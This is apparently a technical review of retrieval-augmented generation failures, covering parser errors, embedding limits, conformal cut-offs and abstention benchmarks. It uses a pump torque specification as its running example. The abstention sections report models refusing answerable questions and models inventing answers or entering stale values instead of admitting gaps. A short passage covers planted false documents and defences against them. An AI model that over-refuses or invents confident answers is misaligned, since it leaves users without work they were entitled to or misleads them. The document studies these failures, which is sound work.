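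The scores are more likely low because models don't learn where to place a new question. In *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026) kept the document embeddings fixed and used the answer key to calculate a good embedding for each question. These embeddings achieved at least 95% recall on nearly all of 20 datasets, while trained models rarely exceeded 50%. On BRIGHT, a set of questions that require reasoning, a fine-tuned model reached 98% on its training questions and 25% on new ones.

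S and colleagues attribute poor retrieval on LIMIT to its unusual texts, which are long lists of unrelated items, and to drowning, in which a larger collection is more likely to contain an irrelevant document that scores higher than the right one. Adding unrelated web passages to a scientific collection cut recall in the first ten results by roughly 20%. Fine-tuning on LIMIT raised the same measure from about 1% to 40%, but recall on ordinary web questions then fell by more than 40%. Weller and colleagues fine-tuned a different model on a different training set and got no higher than 2.8%, so the effect of training is still unclear.

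*The Voronoi Bottleneck* (2026) provides some evidence on the other side, attributing 40.2% of 500 failed product searches to too few embedding dimensions. Its tests went up to only 384 dimensions, so the limit may matter more for small models.

Late interaction has a provable advantage on some questions. In *Retrieval Needs Multivectors*, Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) studied questions with several conditions that each allow alternatives, such as "pumps with lubricated or coated threads that carry steam or hot oil". In their construction, the size of a single embedding must grow exponentially with the number of conditions, while late interaction needs only polynomial growth. The proof is far from practice, though, because it uses about 772 million embeddings per document even with two conditions.

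Their experiment is more relevant to real systems. They fine-tuned one model to produce both kinds of embedding and tested it on 50,000 invented clothing products. Late interaction retrieved about twice as many correct products in the first two results and 62% more in the first hundred.

For the pump question, a pipeline can avoid much of this problem by fetching the clause, the table and the asset record in separate steps.

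### Statistical guarantees and how they break

Conformal prediction sets a cut-off so that a system misses the right item no more often than a chosen rate. In RAG, the item can be a chunk or an answer. When it is an answer, the system returns a set of candidates, and *URAG* (2026) treats a larger set as a sign of greater uncertainty. For the pump, a technician who saw both 76.5 N·m and 85 N·m in the set would know to check the threads.

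To set a cut-off for chunks, a team first collects calibration questions for which experts have marked the right chunk. Suppose there are 19 questions and the team accepts a 10% miss rate. It records the similarity between each question and its right chunk, then sorts the 19 values from lowest to highest:

0.41, 0.52, 0.57, 0.58, … 0.88

The threshold is the value in position 10% × (19 + 1) = 2, which is 0.52. For each new question, the system keeps every chunk with a similarity of at least 0.52.

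If the new question resembles the old ones, its right chunk is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. The system loses that chunk only if it lands in one of the lowest two places, which has a 2/20 = 10% chance. This guarantee holds for any embedding model, even a bad one, although a bad model will let through many more irrelevant chunks.

The guarantee covers only the chunks that experts marked as right. Suppose Table 12 scores 0.71, its footnote scores 0.44, and the cut-off falls between them. If the experts marked only the table, the system meets its guarantee but loses the footnote. To cover all the evidence, the team would have to calibrate on the lowest-scoring chunk that each question needs, which would lower the cut-off and admit more irrelevant material. Even then, the system could not retrieve a footnote that the parser dropped, because that footnote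 would have no score.

The 90% is also an average over questions, known as marginal coverage. If one question in ten concerns a drawing and the rest concern text, a system could reach 90% by keeping the right chunk for 94% of text questions and only 54% of drawing questions. The 90% is an average over possible calibration sets too. With only 19 calibration questions, the chance of choosing a cut-off whose true success rate is below 80% is about one in twelve.

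The counting argument holds only if old and new questions are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. *Filtering with Confidence* (2025) states this condition for conformal prediction in general. A new plant can easily violate this condition. Suppose its manuals use different terms, so every right chunk scores 0.10 lower. The cut-off stays at 0.52, so the system now misses every right chunk that would have scored below 0.62 at the old plant. If that is 30% of right chunks, the miss rate rises from 10% to 30%.

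A new revision can cause the same drop by changing the wording. It can also make the experts' labels out of date, because the chunk they marked as right may now contain the superseded 90 N·m. Even with correct labels, the guarantee is only that the right chunk is kept, so the old revision can pass the cut-off too. The team would need newly labelled questions after each major change.

Geissler, Carella and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Dependable Retrieval-Augmented Generation Using Factual Confidence Prediction*, used conformal prediction to select chunks likely to come from the correct source. Answer quality improved by up to 6% on some datasets. They report that the statistical guarantee doesn't hold in general, because it requires exchangeability, which depends on how the retriever is set up.

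### Predicting how a particular pipeline will do

Theory is most useful for setting upper limits on performance. If a parser drops 8% of footnotes and no other copy exists, the evidence will be available for at most 92% of questions that depend on a single footnote, assuming users ask about all footnotes equally often. An engineer can estimate this limit from a sample of pages before building the other stages.

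Predicting the actual success rate is much harder. It depends on how often stages fail on the same questions and how often later stages correct earlier errors, and an engineer has to measure both on the plant's own documents. Similarly, the embedding proof by Weller and colleagues shows that some combinations must be impossible to retrieve, but it can't be used to predict which types of combination a model will fail on.

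## Experiments that corrupt documents before they are indexed

When a pipeline answers 85 N·m instead of 76.5 N·m, the answer alone doesn't reveal whether the parser dropped the footnote or the search missed it. Researchers can separate the two by running the same pipeline several times on the same questions and changing only the parsed text. One run uses text that people have corrected against the original pages. The others use the output of real parsers, or text that the researchers have damaged on purpose. Chunking, retrieval and the generator stay the same, so the effect of parsing is

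loss from parsing = answer score with corrected text − answer score with parsed text

This difference already allows for repairs by later stages. If the generator works out that "torqne" means "torque", the misreading costs nothing.

### Scores for parsed text

Many parser benchmarks never run the later stages and report only how close the parsed text is to a reference. The basic measure is edit distance, the smallest number of characters that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to correct the text. Dividing it by the length gives the character error rate:

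CER = (insertions + deletions + replacements) / characters in the correct text

If a 2,000-character page has 35 in place of 85 in Table 12 and no other mistakes, its character error rate is 1/2,000, or 0.05%.

For tables, a common score is TEDS, short for tree-edit-distance-based similarity. It treats a table as a tree, with rows inside the table and cells inside the rows:

TEDS = 1 − changes needed / elements in the larger tree

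A missing cell counts as one change, and a cell with partly wrong text counts as a fraction of one. The HTML version of Table 12 has 20 elements. Misreading a torque of 85 as 35 gets one of two characters wrong, which counts as half a change, so the table scores 1 − 0.5/20 = 0.975. A parser that copies every value correctly but tags the four header cells as ordinary cells can score 1 − 4/20 = 0.80, so this harmless difference can lower the score eight times as much as the wrong torque, unless the scoring software treats the two tags alike.

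*ParseBench-2* (Doulcet, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested such scores by making one change at a time to a correct output. Any change that could mislead a reader was required to lower the score by at least ten points out of 100. An earlier formatting score met that target in 5% of cases, and the new one met it in 96%. On one real page, a faithful output and one with an invented table of percentages both received 98.6 under an earlier text score, but 100 and 58.7 under the new one.

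They tuned the new scores on the same test cases, using their own judgement of which errors are serious. They also work for LlamaIndex, whose parser ranks first. More importantly for RAG, they leave it to later work to test whether the new scores predict errors in applications.

### Real parsers compared with corrected text

*OCR Hinders RAG* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced OHRBench, a set of 8,561 pages from textbooks, law, finance, newspapers, manuals, academic papers and administration. The 87 manuals supply 1,724 of the pages. Annotators corrected the output of a commercial parser to make the reference text, and GPT-4o wrote questions from it. The researchers removed faulty questions and those a model could answer without the documents, which left 8,498.

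For each question, the search passed two chunks to the generator. The scores below are averages over two search methods, BM25 and an embedding model, and two small generators with 7 and 8 billion parameters. The retrieval score measures how much of the evidence text the chunks contain. The answer score is an F1 score that measures how closely the generated answer matches a short reference answer.

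| Source of the text | Edit distance | Retrieval | All answers | Answers about charts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected by people | – | 70.0 | 36.1 | 32.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.18 | 59.2 | 31.1 | 19.0 |
| MinerU | 0.24 | 50.1 | 30.0 | 9.3 |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 0.28 | 55.8 | 29.6 | 22.9 |
| Marker | 0.28 | 56.6 | 29.5 | 10.0 |
| GOT | 0.27 | 45.4 | 24.6 | 8.2 |

The best parser scored 5 F1 points lower than corrected text, a drop of about 14%. The low score for corrected text suggests that these pipelines had plenty of problems besides parsing. It doesn't mean that 64% of those answers were wrong, since F1 gives partial credit and falls when an answer contains extra words.

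Edit distance predicted the results only loosely. MinerU's text was closer to the reference than Marker's, but the search recovered less of the evidence from it. Azure, a commercial parser, had the lowest edit distance (0.17). Its text scored 33.8 with Qwen2-7B as the generator, the best of the parsers in that comparison. With Llama-3.1-8B, the same text scored 24.0, behind MinerU's 28.5. A manual check suggested that Azure's formatting tags interfered with Llama's answers. Picking a parser by edit distance alone could therefore make answers worse.

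Charts caused the largest losses because several parsers skipped them or extracted little from them. The best parsers have since improved. In late 2026, Doulcet and colleagues reported chart scores from 1.2 to 92.6 out of 100, and several parsers with default settings still described charts without extracting the data.

OHRBench tested parsers and generators from 2024 and early 2025, so the sizes of the losses it reports are probably out of date, though the causes may remain relevant for longer.

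### Misread content and untidy markup

Zhang and colleagues also added two kinds of noise to the documents. To create semantic noise, which changes the content, they made page images look like poor scans, with shadows, folds, blur and slight rotation, then ran three parsers on them. To create formatting noise, which changes only the markup, they added bold and italic marks, line breaks, table rules and alternative codes for the same symbol to the corrected text.

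Semantic noise did far more harm. When it affected over 60% of the questions, the scores of most search methods and generators fell by nearly half. The embedding model was no more robust than BM25, although one might expect it to handle misspelt words better. Scores fell more on questions about tables, formulas and charts than on questions about plain text.

Formatting noise hardly affected questions about plain text. On the other questions, it reduced the embedding model's performance by at most 12.7%, Llama-3.1-8B's by at most 9.1%, and the larger Qwen2-72B's by about 7%. Model size helped less with semantic noise, where the parser misreads content, because a better model can ignore stray asterisks but cannot recover a number that the parser got wrong. Among questions whose evidence was damaged, Qwen2-72B outperformed Qwen2-7B by 9.4 percentage points under formatting noise and 3.5 under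 semantic noise, both measured as a share of all questions.

Questions counted as unaffected if more than 95% of their evidence text survived, even if a digit in it was wrong. For example, changing 85 to 35 in 100 characters of evidence leaves 99% of the text intact. The results therefore measure the effect of fairly heavy damage, and some of the "clean" questions may have had wrong values in their evidence.

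Errors were common even without added noise. The researchers compared blocks of about 130 tokens from ordinary parser output with the reference text. Among MinerU's table blocks, 79% contained wrong text and 58% had the wrong structure.

They also stored the same tables in different formats. HTML did worst in retrieval, while Markdown did worst when the generator received the right page, because it can't represent merged cells. Over the whole pipeline, HTML was worse, and the best combination used Markdown with the embedding model and Qwen2-72B. Kim and colleagues found that models read the two formats about equally well, but their test didn't include search. HTML tags fill chunks with text unrelated to any question, which may explain the difference. A pipeline could search a Markdown copy of each table and give the generator the HTML.

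### Hard documents from industry

*When Good OCR Is Not Enough* (Sun, wangdexian and colleagues, 2026) starts from 10,000 documents used in 12 industries. Most were simple, but eleven types of document caused a disproportionate share of failures. These include pages with watermarks, tables that run over several pages, and very wide charts. The paper's benchmark, InduOCRBench, contains 570 documents (3,402 pages), chosen to represent all eleven types well.

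They tested ten parsers, each with the same search, reranker and generator (GPT-5). All ten scored lower on the new set than on OmniDocBench. PaddleOCR-VL, the best of them on the new set, fell from 92.9 to 78.2, and HunyuanOCR's score for tables fell from 91.8 to 52.5.

One example is a contract in which someone had struck out the old terms, changing the delivery time from 90 days to 60 and the penalty from $5,000 a day to $2,000. The parser copied every character but dropped the strikethrough, so the text read "ninety (90) sixty (60) days" and "$5,000 $2,000 per day". The generator did not determine which terms applied and attributed the conflicting values to drafting errors. The same thing would happen to a manual in which an engineer had struck out 90 N·m and written 85 N·m beside it.

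For documents in which underlining, colour or strikethrough carries meaning, parsing accuracy averaged 82.9% across the ten parsers and answer accuracy averaged 52.8%. The researchers wrote these questions by hand to refer to styling, such as underlining, so a parser that drops the styling is bound to do badly.

On pages with watermarks, by contrast, parsing accuracy was 80.5% but 90.2% of the answers were correct. The corresponding figures for pages with complex backgrounds were 77.4% and 88.7%. A generator can often guess a half-hidden word from the rest of the sentence, and a question may not depend on the damaged words.

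Sun and colleagues also describe parsing errors in multi-page tables as partly compensated for, because parsing accuracy was 40.7% and answer accuracy was 63.8%. But these percentages measure different things. A question that needs only one cell can be answered correctly without any repair, even if the rest of the table's structure is broken. It would be better to compare answers from the parsed tables with answers from clean text.

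The paper reports 100% correct answers from clean text for every document type in the main comparison, but an average of 89.76% in the additional analysis. Sun and colleagues don't explain the difference. A perfect score on all eleven types would be surprising, so they may have kept only questions that the pipeline answered correctly from clean text, or divided every score by the clean-text score. If they selected questions that way, parsed text could not score higher than clean text, and some of the apparent loss from parsing could be ordinary variation in the generator's answers.

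The lower figure looks more like a direct measurement. With PaddleOCR-VL's text, 73.5% of answers were correct, a loss of 16.2 points from that figure. The loss was almost the same (16.7 points) when a language model chose the chunk boundaries, so it doesn't depend on one way of chunking.

### Losses in retrieval and in generation

Sun and colleagues compared PaddleOCR-VL with clean text on two measures: how much of the needed evidence the search returned, and how many answers were correct. The changes are in percentage points:

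| Document type | Evidence retrieved | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Very wide pages | −21.8 | −20.2 |
| Very long pages | −21.7 | −21.9 |
| Several columns | −19.6 | −32.0 |
| Tables over several pages | −11.1 | −22.0 |
| Meaning in visual style | −10.6 | −41.2 |

For very wide and very long pages, retrieval quality and answer quality fell by about the same amount, which suggests that the generator mostly failed because it never received the evidence. For the other three types, answer quality fell by more than retrieval quality.

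The researchers call the last type generation-sensitive, but the fault is in parsing, although it first becomes visible in the answer. An LLM judge decided whether the retrieved passages contained the evidence, and a judge could reasonably count it as found in the contract because "sixty (60) days" is still there. But the text no longer shows that 60 replaced 90, and a better generator couldn't recover that from the same words.

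Parsers can also lose evidence by joining lines in the wrong order. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Document Parsers Break?*, put small marks on 1,000 pages and ran the same 975 questions on the parsed text. Some marks only erased part of the page, while others covered the same area, about 0.1% of the page, but crossed lines of text or the edges of layout blocks, which can make a parser skip a line and join the text on either side.

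With the parser MinerU, BM25 returned a chunk containing the answer among its first five results for 94.6% of questions on the undamaged pages. That share fell only to 93.8% with plain erasure, but to 81.0% with the marks that disturbed the layout. The share of exact answers fell from 63.5% to 63.1% with erasure and to 56.2% with the marks. A second parser showed the same pattern. The search covered only chunks from the right page, so the drop mostly reflects missing or broken-up text. The losses could be larger in a full collection, where chunks from other pages could also rank in the top five.

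Chen and colleagues also tested a newer vision-language parser on 80 pages. The marks across the layout again damaged its output more than plain erasure did, but the differences in retrieval and answers were small enough that they could be due to chance.

In *StruNRAG*, Gao, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested reading-order errors directly, using 2,132 questions about Chinese and English documents. They inserted stray lines into the text, mixed paragraphs from different places, and mixed individual lines. In an invented example of mixed lines, one column of the pump manual has "Tighten the bolts to / the torque in Table 12" and the other has "Lubricate the threads / only if the seal is new". A parser that reads straight across the page produces "Tighten the bolts to lubricate the threads the torque in Table 12 only if the seal is new."

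All this damage consistently made retrieval worse, but generation held up better than the researchers had expected. Advanced models could handle a stray line but struggled when the damage broke up the wider context. The overall resilience of generation seems to conflict with the table above, where answer scores for multi-column documents fell further than retrieval scores. This may be because Sun and colleagues added questions about multi-column pages and multi-page tables that were designed to expose structural errors.

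### Using page images instead

A generator that reads page images doesn't depend on the parser's text. Zhang and colleagues compared VisRAG, which searches and reads page images, with text pipelines that used the same generator. VisRAG scored 40.2, while the pipelines scored 40.6 with text from Qwen2.5-VL and 46.8 with corrected text. VisRAG did better than the parsed text on charts (30.6 versus 22.7) and worse on plain text.

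Sun and colleagues kept the text search but gave GPT-5 the images of the retrieved pages. Accuracy fell from 73.5% to 52.9%. Searching clean text raised it only to 54.0%, so the main difficulty was reading the images rather than finding the pages. By contrast, Loison and colleagues found almost no difference between text and images on professional documents. The extreme pages in InduOCRBench may explain the different results, because a very long or wide page loses detail when software shrinks it to fit the model's input.

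The exception was documents with meaningful styling, where images raised accuracy from 40.3% to 51.6% because they show strikethrough. A pipeline could therefore send images only for pages where a layout detector finds struck-out text or handwritten corrections, and send text for the rest.

### Errors that nothing downstream corrects

Repair depends on redundancy. The sentence around a misspelt word usually limits what the word could be, but a number in a table often has no such context. A torque of 35 N·m, for example, is perfectly possible. *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* gives two more examples from clean pages. One parser changed a pressure by six orders of magnitude, and another added a digit to a software timeout, making it ten times longer. An engineer might notice the wrong pressure but could easily miss the wrong timeout.

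Recovering a document's structure more accurately doesn't remove these errors. *WeVisDoc* (2026) reports that a second round of training fixed missing table regions and wrong reading order in a set of example pages, but wrong numbers and characters remained on the degraded ones. The researchers picked these pages to illustrate kinds of error, so the examples don't show how common the errors are.

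A wrong digit also gets through the later checks. The search ranks the chunk about as high as before, the generator copies the number, and a judge given only the parsed text approves it, as with the dropped footnote. The error in the struck-out contract was easier to detect because the parser kept both values and the generator reported a problem. If the parser had kept only the struck-out value, the answer would have looked normal.

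In *RAGStress*, Yang, Ma and Du (2026) measured how far models follow fluent but false documents. They turned multiple-choice exam questions into short reference articles and had a language model write damaged versions. Llama 3.1 8B answered 42.3% of the questions correctly without documents and 98.6% with clean ones. Its score fell to 27%, lower than with no documents, when the articles gave a plausible wrong answer in the same confident style.

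These articles contain deliberate falsehoods but no parsing errors, and the search had no clean copy to find. A "numeric typo" condition in the same experiment did much less harm, but the altered articles still stated the correct answer to the question. The result is therefore not evidence that typos would do little harm in a torque table such as Table 12, where the number is the answer.

### What damaged and difficult documents leave out

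To make their distortions realistic, Zhang and colleagues had one annotator adjust them until another could no longer tell the damaged pages from naturally poor ones. The way errors repeat is harder to imitate. A parser that treats † as a stray mark will drop it from every table in every manual. If errors were random, a second copy of a manual might keep the mark, but a consistent error removes it from both copies. Random damage at the same average rate could therefore make a collection look safer than it is.

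Results also depend on how the researchers define the amount of damage. A plant can't compare its own scans with a stated percentage of damage unless it knows exactly what that percentage measures. The same problem applies to the corrupted identifiers in the TechDocRAG test.

In both OHRBench and InduOCRBench, annotators produced the corrected text by editing machine output, and language models wrote most of the questions from documents or their corrected text. An error the annotators missed could therefore end up in the reference answer. OHRBench also left out charts without clear numerical values, and neither benchmark has a category for piping diagrams or other engineering drawings.

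The wording of the questions seems to matter less for comparing parsers. When Zhang and colleagues had people rewrite 100 of the questions, scores fell from 27.2 to 23.2 with corrected text and from 23.1 to 20.0 with Qwen2.5-VL's text, but the order of the parsers stayed the same.

InduOCRBench has a different limitation, because Sun and colleagues deliberately chose hard documents. Their average loss of 16.2 points doesn't apply to a collection of mostly clean word-processor files. A plant could estimate its own loss by weighting the loss for each document type by the share of its questions that concern that type. If 2% of questions concern pages with struck-out values and accuracy on those questions falls by 41.2 points, they lower the overall score by only 0.8 points. But struck-out values mark places where someone changed a specification, so a wrong answer there may matter more than its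 small effect on the overall score implies.

The plant can also run the experiment on its own documents by correcting a sample of pages and asking the same questions of both versions. A random sample shows the typical loss but can miss rare problems. If 2% of pages have struck-out values, a random sample of 100 pages has about a 13% chance of containing none of them, so the team should add some of those pages and report their results separately.

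## Experiments that change the passages given to the model

The generator can give a wrong torque even when the text has been parsed perfectly. To study the generator alone, researchers bypass the search, choose the passages themselves and ask the same question with different contexts. For the pump, one context could contain clause 7.3.2, the whole of Table 12 and the asset record, and another could leave out the asset record. If the model answers 76.5 N·m from the first and a confident 85 N·m from the second, the generator is at fault, because it should have indicated that the second context didn't give the state of the threads.

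### Missing evidence

Joren and colleagues sorted contexts into complete and incomplete ones instead of removing evidence from them. In their most careful test, people labelled 115 pairs of a question and a context, 63 as sufficient and 52 as insufficient. Many of the insufficient contexts contained closely related material, such as a passage about the person named in the question. The figures are percentages of answers:

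| Model | Wrong, sufficient context | Wrong, insufficient context | Abstained, insufficient context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14.3 | 40.4 | 50.0 |
| GPT-4o | 12.7 | 15.4 | 61.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.2 | 36.5 | 53.8 |

Better retrieval can't fix the errors in the first column, because the models already had sufficient context. With insufficient context, all three models abstained at least half the time, but two of them gave a wrong answer more than a third of the time. Each question counts for about two percentage points, so small differences between models mean little.

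To sort larger sets, the researchers used a language model as a rater, which matched the human labels on 93% of the pairs without seeing the right answers. On these sets, strong models still answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly when the context was insufficient. Sometimes they had learned the missing fact in training, and sometimes they could guess because the question had only two possible answers. A rule of abstaining whenever the context is insufficient would therefore discard many correct answers. It would discard fewer at a plant, where the model is unlikely to have learned anything about pump P-204B in training.

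*Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) summarises the same study and highlights a more alarming result, that the model Gemma gave wrong answers to 10.2% of questions with no context and 66.1% with insufficient context. This comparison probably exaggerates the harm, because the first figure covers all the questions and the second covers only those with insufficient context, which may be harder.

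As a remedy, Joren and colleagues proposed selective answering. The generator estimates the probability that its answer is right, and a small statistical model combines this estimate with the rater's label to predict errors. The system answers only when the predicted risk is below a chosen threshold. Two measures describe the result:

coverage = questions answered / all questions

selective accuracy = correct answers / questions answered

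Raising the risk threshold increases coverage and usually lowers selective accuracy. Adding the rater's label to the generator's confidence improved selective accuracy by up to 2% to 10%, depending on the model and dataset. It didn't help Gemma on one set of multi-step questions, which it rarely answered correctly anyway.

Training a small model to abstain worked badly. The researchers fine-tuned Mistral 7B on 2,000 examples, after changing the answer to "I don't know" in a fifth of them that had insufficient context. On the multi-step questions, the trained model abstained 2.2% of the time, down from 11.8% before training.

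### Newer models and repeated searches

*DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested 27 newer models on questions about the video game Minecraft. The search covered the game's wiki as it stood in March 2025, and 300 of the 1,000 questions were about features documented later. For example, one question was how much protection copper horse armour gives, but the retrieved pages listed only leather, iron, gold and diamond armour. A model passed if it said it lacked the information, and failed if it invented a number or stated that copper armour didn't exist.

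On average, models acknowledged the gap in 17.1% of cases without retrieval and 56.4% with one search. Joren and colleagues found instead that retrieval made models abstain less, but they counted abstentions over all questions, including those that retrieval had made answerable, while Thakur and colleagues counted only unanswerable ones. A list of four armours without copper may also make the gap easier to notice.

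Letting the model search up to two more times lowered the rate to 46.4%. Accuracy on the answerable questions barely changed, from 68.5% to 69.3%. In one case, a model correctly declined to answer a question about an unfamiliar creature, the Sulfur Cube, then searched again and answered from a passage about Magma Cubes. The same error could occur if a search for pump P-204B returned the record for P-204A.

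Google Research's *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform’s Agentic RAG* recommends the opposite approach of searching until the context is sufficient. In its example, a project document gives only a server's ID, so the system has to look up the specifications in another database. The pump question has the same structure, and a second search could find the asset record. Repeated searching had little chance to help in the Minecraft test because the first search had already found the right passage for 91% of the answerable questions. Extra searches therefore look useful when the first results point to a specific missing record, and riskier when they return only similar items.

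Newer or larger models were not reliably better at acknowledging gaps. *AbstentionOPSD* (2026) offers an explanation for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. They often identify the missing information in those steps, then invent a default assumption and answer anyway. For the pump, a model might note that the state of the threads is unknown, assume they are dry and answer 85 N·m.

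An experiment with newer models still shows the problem, although it used data-analysis tasks instead of documents. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) gave Claude agents, including ones running Opus 5.5, the option of answering that the data were insufficient. They never chose it when the data were intact, but chose it in 57% of runs when the researchers withdrew the evidence. Without the option, they had given the expected answer in 77% of those runs, so an accuracy score alone would not have revealed that evidence was missing.

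### Related passages and their position

A distractor is a passage that doesn't help to answer the question. Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues (2026), in *MUDDLE*, separated the effect of its topic from that of its length. They took 270 questions about long documents and added either two or four documents on a similar topic, or the same number of random ones of similar length. None of the added documents contained the answer. These are the percentages of correct answers:

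| Model | Source alone | With four random documents | With four similar documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-mini | 76.3 | 74.8 | 70.7 |
| grok-4.3 | 74.4 | 70.7 | 68.2 |
| gemini-3.5-flash | 73.3 | 71.1 | 72.6 |

With four similar documents added, grok-4.3 answered about 17 fewer of the 270 questions correctly and gpt-5-mini about 15 fewer, while Gemini's score barely changed. The gap in accuracy between similar and random documents was widest for gpt-5-mini. The researchers ran each condition once, so differences of a point or two could be chance. But distractors still reduce some current models' accuracy, and adding four manuals for similar pumps to the right manual would probably cause more errors than adding four unrelated reports.

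A pipeline can assess the passages before answering and remove the ones that look unhelpful. *A Single Pass Captures the Gain of Document Assessment in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) found that this improved answers. Passages belonging to other questions were easy to separate from the evidence, but those containing a plausible wrong answer were harder. Averaging three quality judgements was no more reliable than making one, so a pipeline can save computation by making only one.

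The effect of position has shrunk more clearly. Older research found a "lost in the middle" effect, in which models overlooked evidence placed between other documents. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* that this could lower GPT-3.5's accuracy by more than 20 points. They repeated the test with 20 documents, placing the one that contained the answer in five different positions. In English, GPT-5.2's accuracy differed by only 2.1 points between its best and worst positions, or about ten of 500 questions. The gap was 6.8 points for the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B, and it was often wider in other languages.

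Li and colleagues filled the other 19 places with random documents, which are easier to ignore than real search results. Position also seems to matter more when models read images. *BERAG* (2026) gave Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model, 20 documents for each question about a picture and found that it still did much better when the right document was among the first four. Testing page order on the model in use is therefore worthwhile for a pipeline that gives the generator page images, but probably less useful for one that uses a large text model.

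### Documents that contradict what the model learned

A common experiment replaces the right answer in a passage with a plausible wrong one. The model can detect the change only if it remembers the original fact or finds it elsewhere in the context. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) put one altered passage among four that didn't contain the answer, and instructions to abstain did not protect the small models it tested. This isn't surprising, since a passage with a changed value can look as reliable as the original.

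In RAG, a model needs to follow correct documents even when they differ from its training. In the data-analysis study, the researchers also altered some data to point to a different answer. The Claude agents still gave the original answer in 30% of those runs, or 21% when they could say that the data were insufficient. They may have relied on expected scientific results instead of their own analysis. A small model made the opposite mistake in the exam-question experiment by Yang and colleagues, following false articles even on subjects it partly knew.

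The two studies used different tasks and models, so it is hard to say which mistake is more common. For the torque on one plant's pump, following a wrong document seems the greater danger, since the model has learned little that would contradict it. The model could make the other mistake with general engineering rules. If it has learned a different reduction for lubricated threads, it might apply that instead of the 10% in the footnote.

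### Two revisions of one manual

The superseded manual creates a conflict within the collection. As with the PyTorch pages, an embedding search can hardly tell the two revisions apart.

Stuhlmann and colleagues addressed this by indexing the order of the versions and storing the changes between them as separate facts. Their system reached 94.4% accuracy, and on software documentation it beat ordinary retrieval by 27 to 54 percentage points. This is strong evidence for recording versions during ingestion, at least for collections with a known version history. The results don't show what a generator does when it receives both revisions.

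In *RefusalBench*, Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) rewrote the contexts of answerable questions to be contradictory, incomplete or otherwise defective, for example by giving a company's revenue as both $10 million and $12 million. Models had to refuse and name the right kind of defect. The best model did so in 73.0% of cases with a single document, but only 47.4% with several. Because refusals for the wrong reason scored nothing, these averages across six kinds of defect understate how often models declined to answer.

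A model that receives only the old revision of the pump specification will probably answer 90 N·m. If it receives both revisions without dates or status, it should report the disagreement. If one is marked as superseded, it should use the other. A plant can test all three cases with a few dozen specifications that have changed, and swap the order of the revisions to check that the model isn't just choosing the first one.

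The required answer format can also affect whether a model repeats an outdated value. *Reclaim Evaluation* (2026) tested agents whose stored notes retained a stale, wrong value. The strongest models declined to give a value when they could answer in ordinary text, but when the software required a number, they gave the stale one 72% to 100% of the time. One Claude Sonnet model declined on half the problems when its notes were blank, even when a number was required, but gave the stale value every time its notes contained one. Maintenance software with a compulsory torque field could therefore lead a model to enter an outdated value such as 90 N·m when it would otherwise have declined, so the field should accept "unknown".

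### Planted documents

Someone may also deliberately add false documents to a collection. In the exam-question experiment, confident false articles made a small model less accurate than it was with no documents. In a working system, the effect would also depend on whether the false document enters the collection and ranks high enough to be retrieved, which that experiment didn't test. The basic defence is to control who can add documents and record where each one came from. Other defences screen passages after retrieval, as *GuardRAG* (2026) does, or compare answers drawn from separate sources. Comparing sources works less well for a torque value that appears in only one current manual, because copies of a false or outdated value could outnumber it. Screening needs a cut-off for blocking a passage. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026) criticises benchmarks that reward a defence for ranking suspicious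 documents without properly testing its decisions about which to block.

### Answering too often and too rarely

A system that always refuses never gives a wrong torque, but it's useless. Tests of abstention therefore need answerable questions too. In the Minecraft benchmark, the models differed widely on both measures, here with one search per question:

| Model | Acknowledged the gap in unanswerable questions (%) | Attempted answerable questions (%) |
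|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B, with reasoning | 15.6 | 99.9 |
| Gemma 4 31B, without reasoning | 83.3 | 95.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, without reasoning | 87.7 | 78.7 |
| Trust-Align 3B, trained to abstain | 89.3 | 43.6 |

Gemma 4 31B's result shows that a model can recognise most gaps in the passages without refusing many answerable questions. However, Gemma also helped check the benchmark's questions, which may have favoured it. Trust-Align's training raised its model's score on unanswerable questions from 35.7%, but the model then refused more than half of the answerable ones.

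If technicians ask 1,000 questions and the plant's documents can't answer 100 of them, then at the rates in the table, Gemma would refuse about 39 answerable questions and fail to acknowledge that 17 are unanswerable. Gemini would refuse about 192 answerable questions and fail to acknowledge 12 unanswerable ones. Gemini's 153 extra refusals would prevent between four and five failures, so they are worthwhile only if one failure does as much harm as about 35 unnecessary refusals. A wrong torque on a hot pump might do that much harm, but a wrong part number in a draft order probably wouldn't.

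Instructions can shift the balance between answering and refusing as much as the choice of model. In RefusalBench, GPT-4o missed only 4.3% of the refusals it should have made, but it wrongly refused more than 60% of answerable questions. That benchmark's prompt tells models to use only the context, and when Thakur and colleagues tried it, it made models decline many answerable Minecraft questions too. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026) suggests that small models such as Llama-3.1-8B also refuse too often, because they can't work out answers that the context supports.

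A conditional answer often avoids the choice between answering and refusing. If the asset record is missing but Table 12 and its footnote are complete, the generator can give the torque above 80 °C as 85 N·m for dry threads and 76.5 N·m for lubricated ones. The technician can then check the threads. A benchmark that scores replies only as answers or refusals may give this one no credit.

### How real search results differ

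*Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?* (Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues, 2025) compares hand-built contexts with the output of real searches. It measures how distracting a passage is by giving a model only that passage and recording the probability that the model answers instead of declining. It calls a passage a hard distractor if this probability is above 80%.

In the hand-built contexts, the position of the one relevant passage changed accuracy by up to five points. Adding a hard distractor to the five passages lowered Qwen 2.5 7B's accuracy by about six points, and the drop was larger when the distractor was in a position the model favoured. But when the researchers used real search results, arranging them to match the model's favoured positions worked no better than shuffling them. With dense retrieval, more than 60% of questions had at least one hard distractor in the first ten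 results. These distractors usually ranked near the relevant passages, so moving the top results to a favoured position increased the influence of both.

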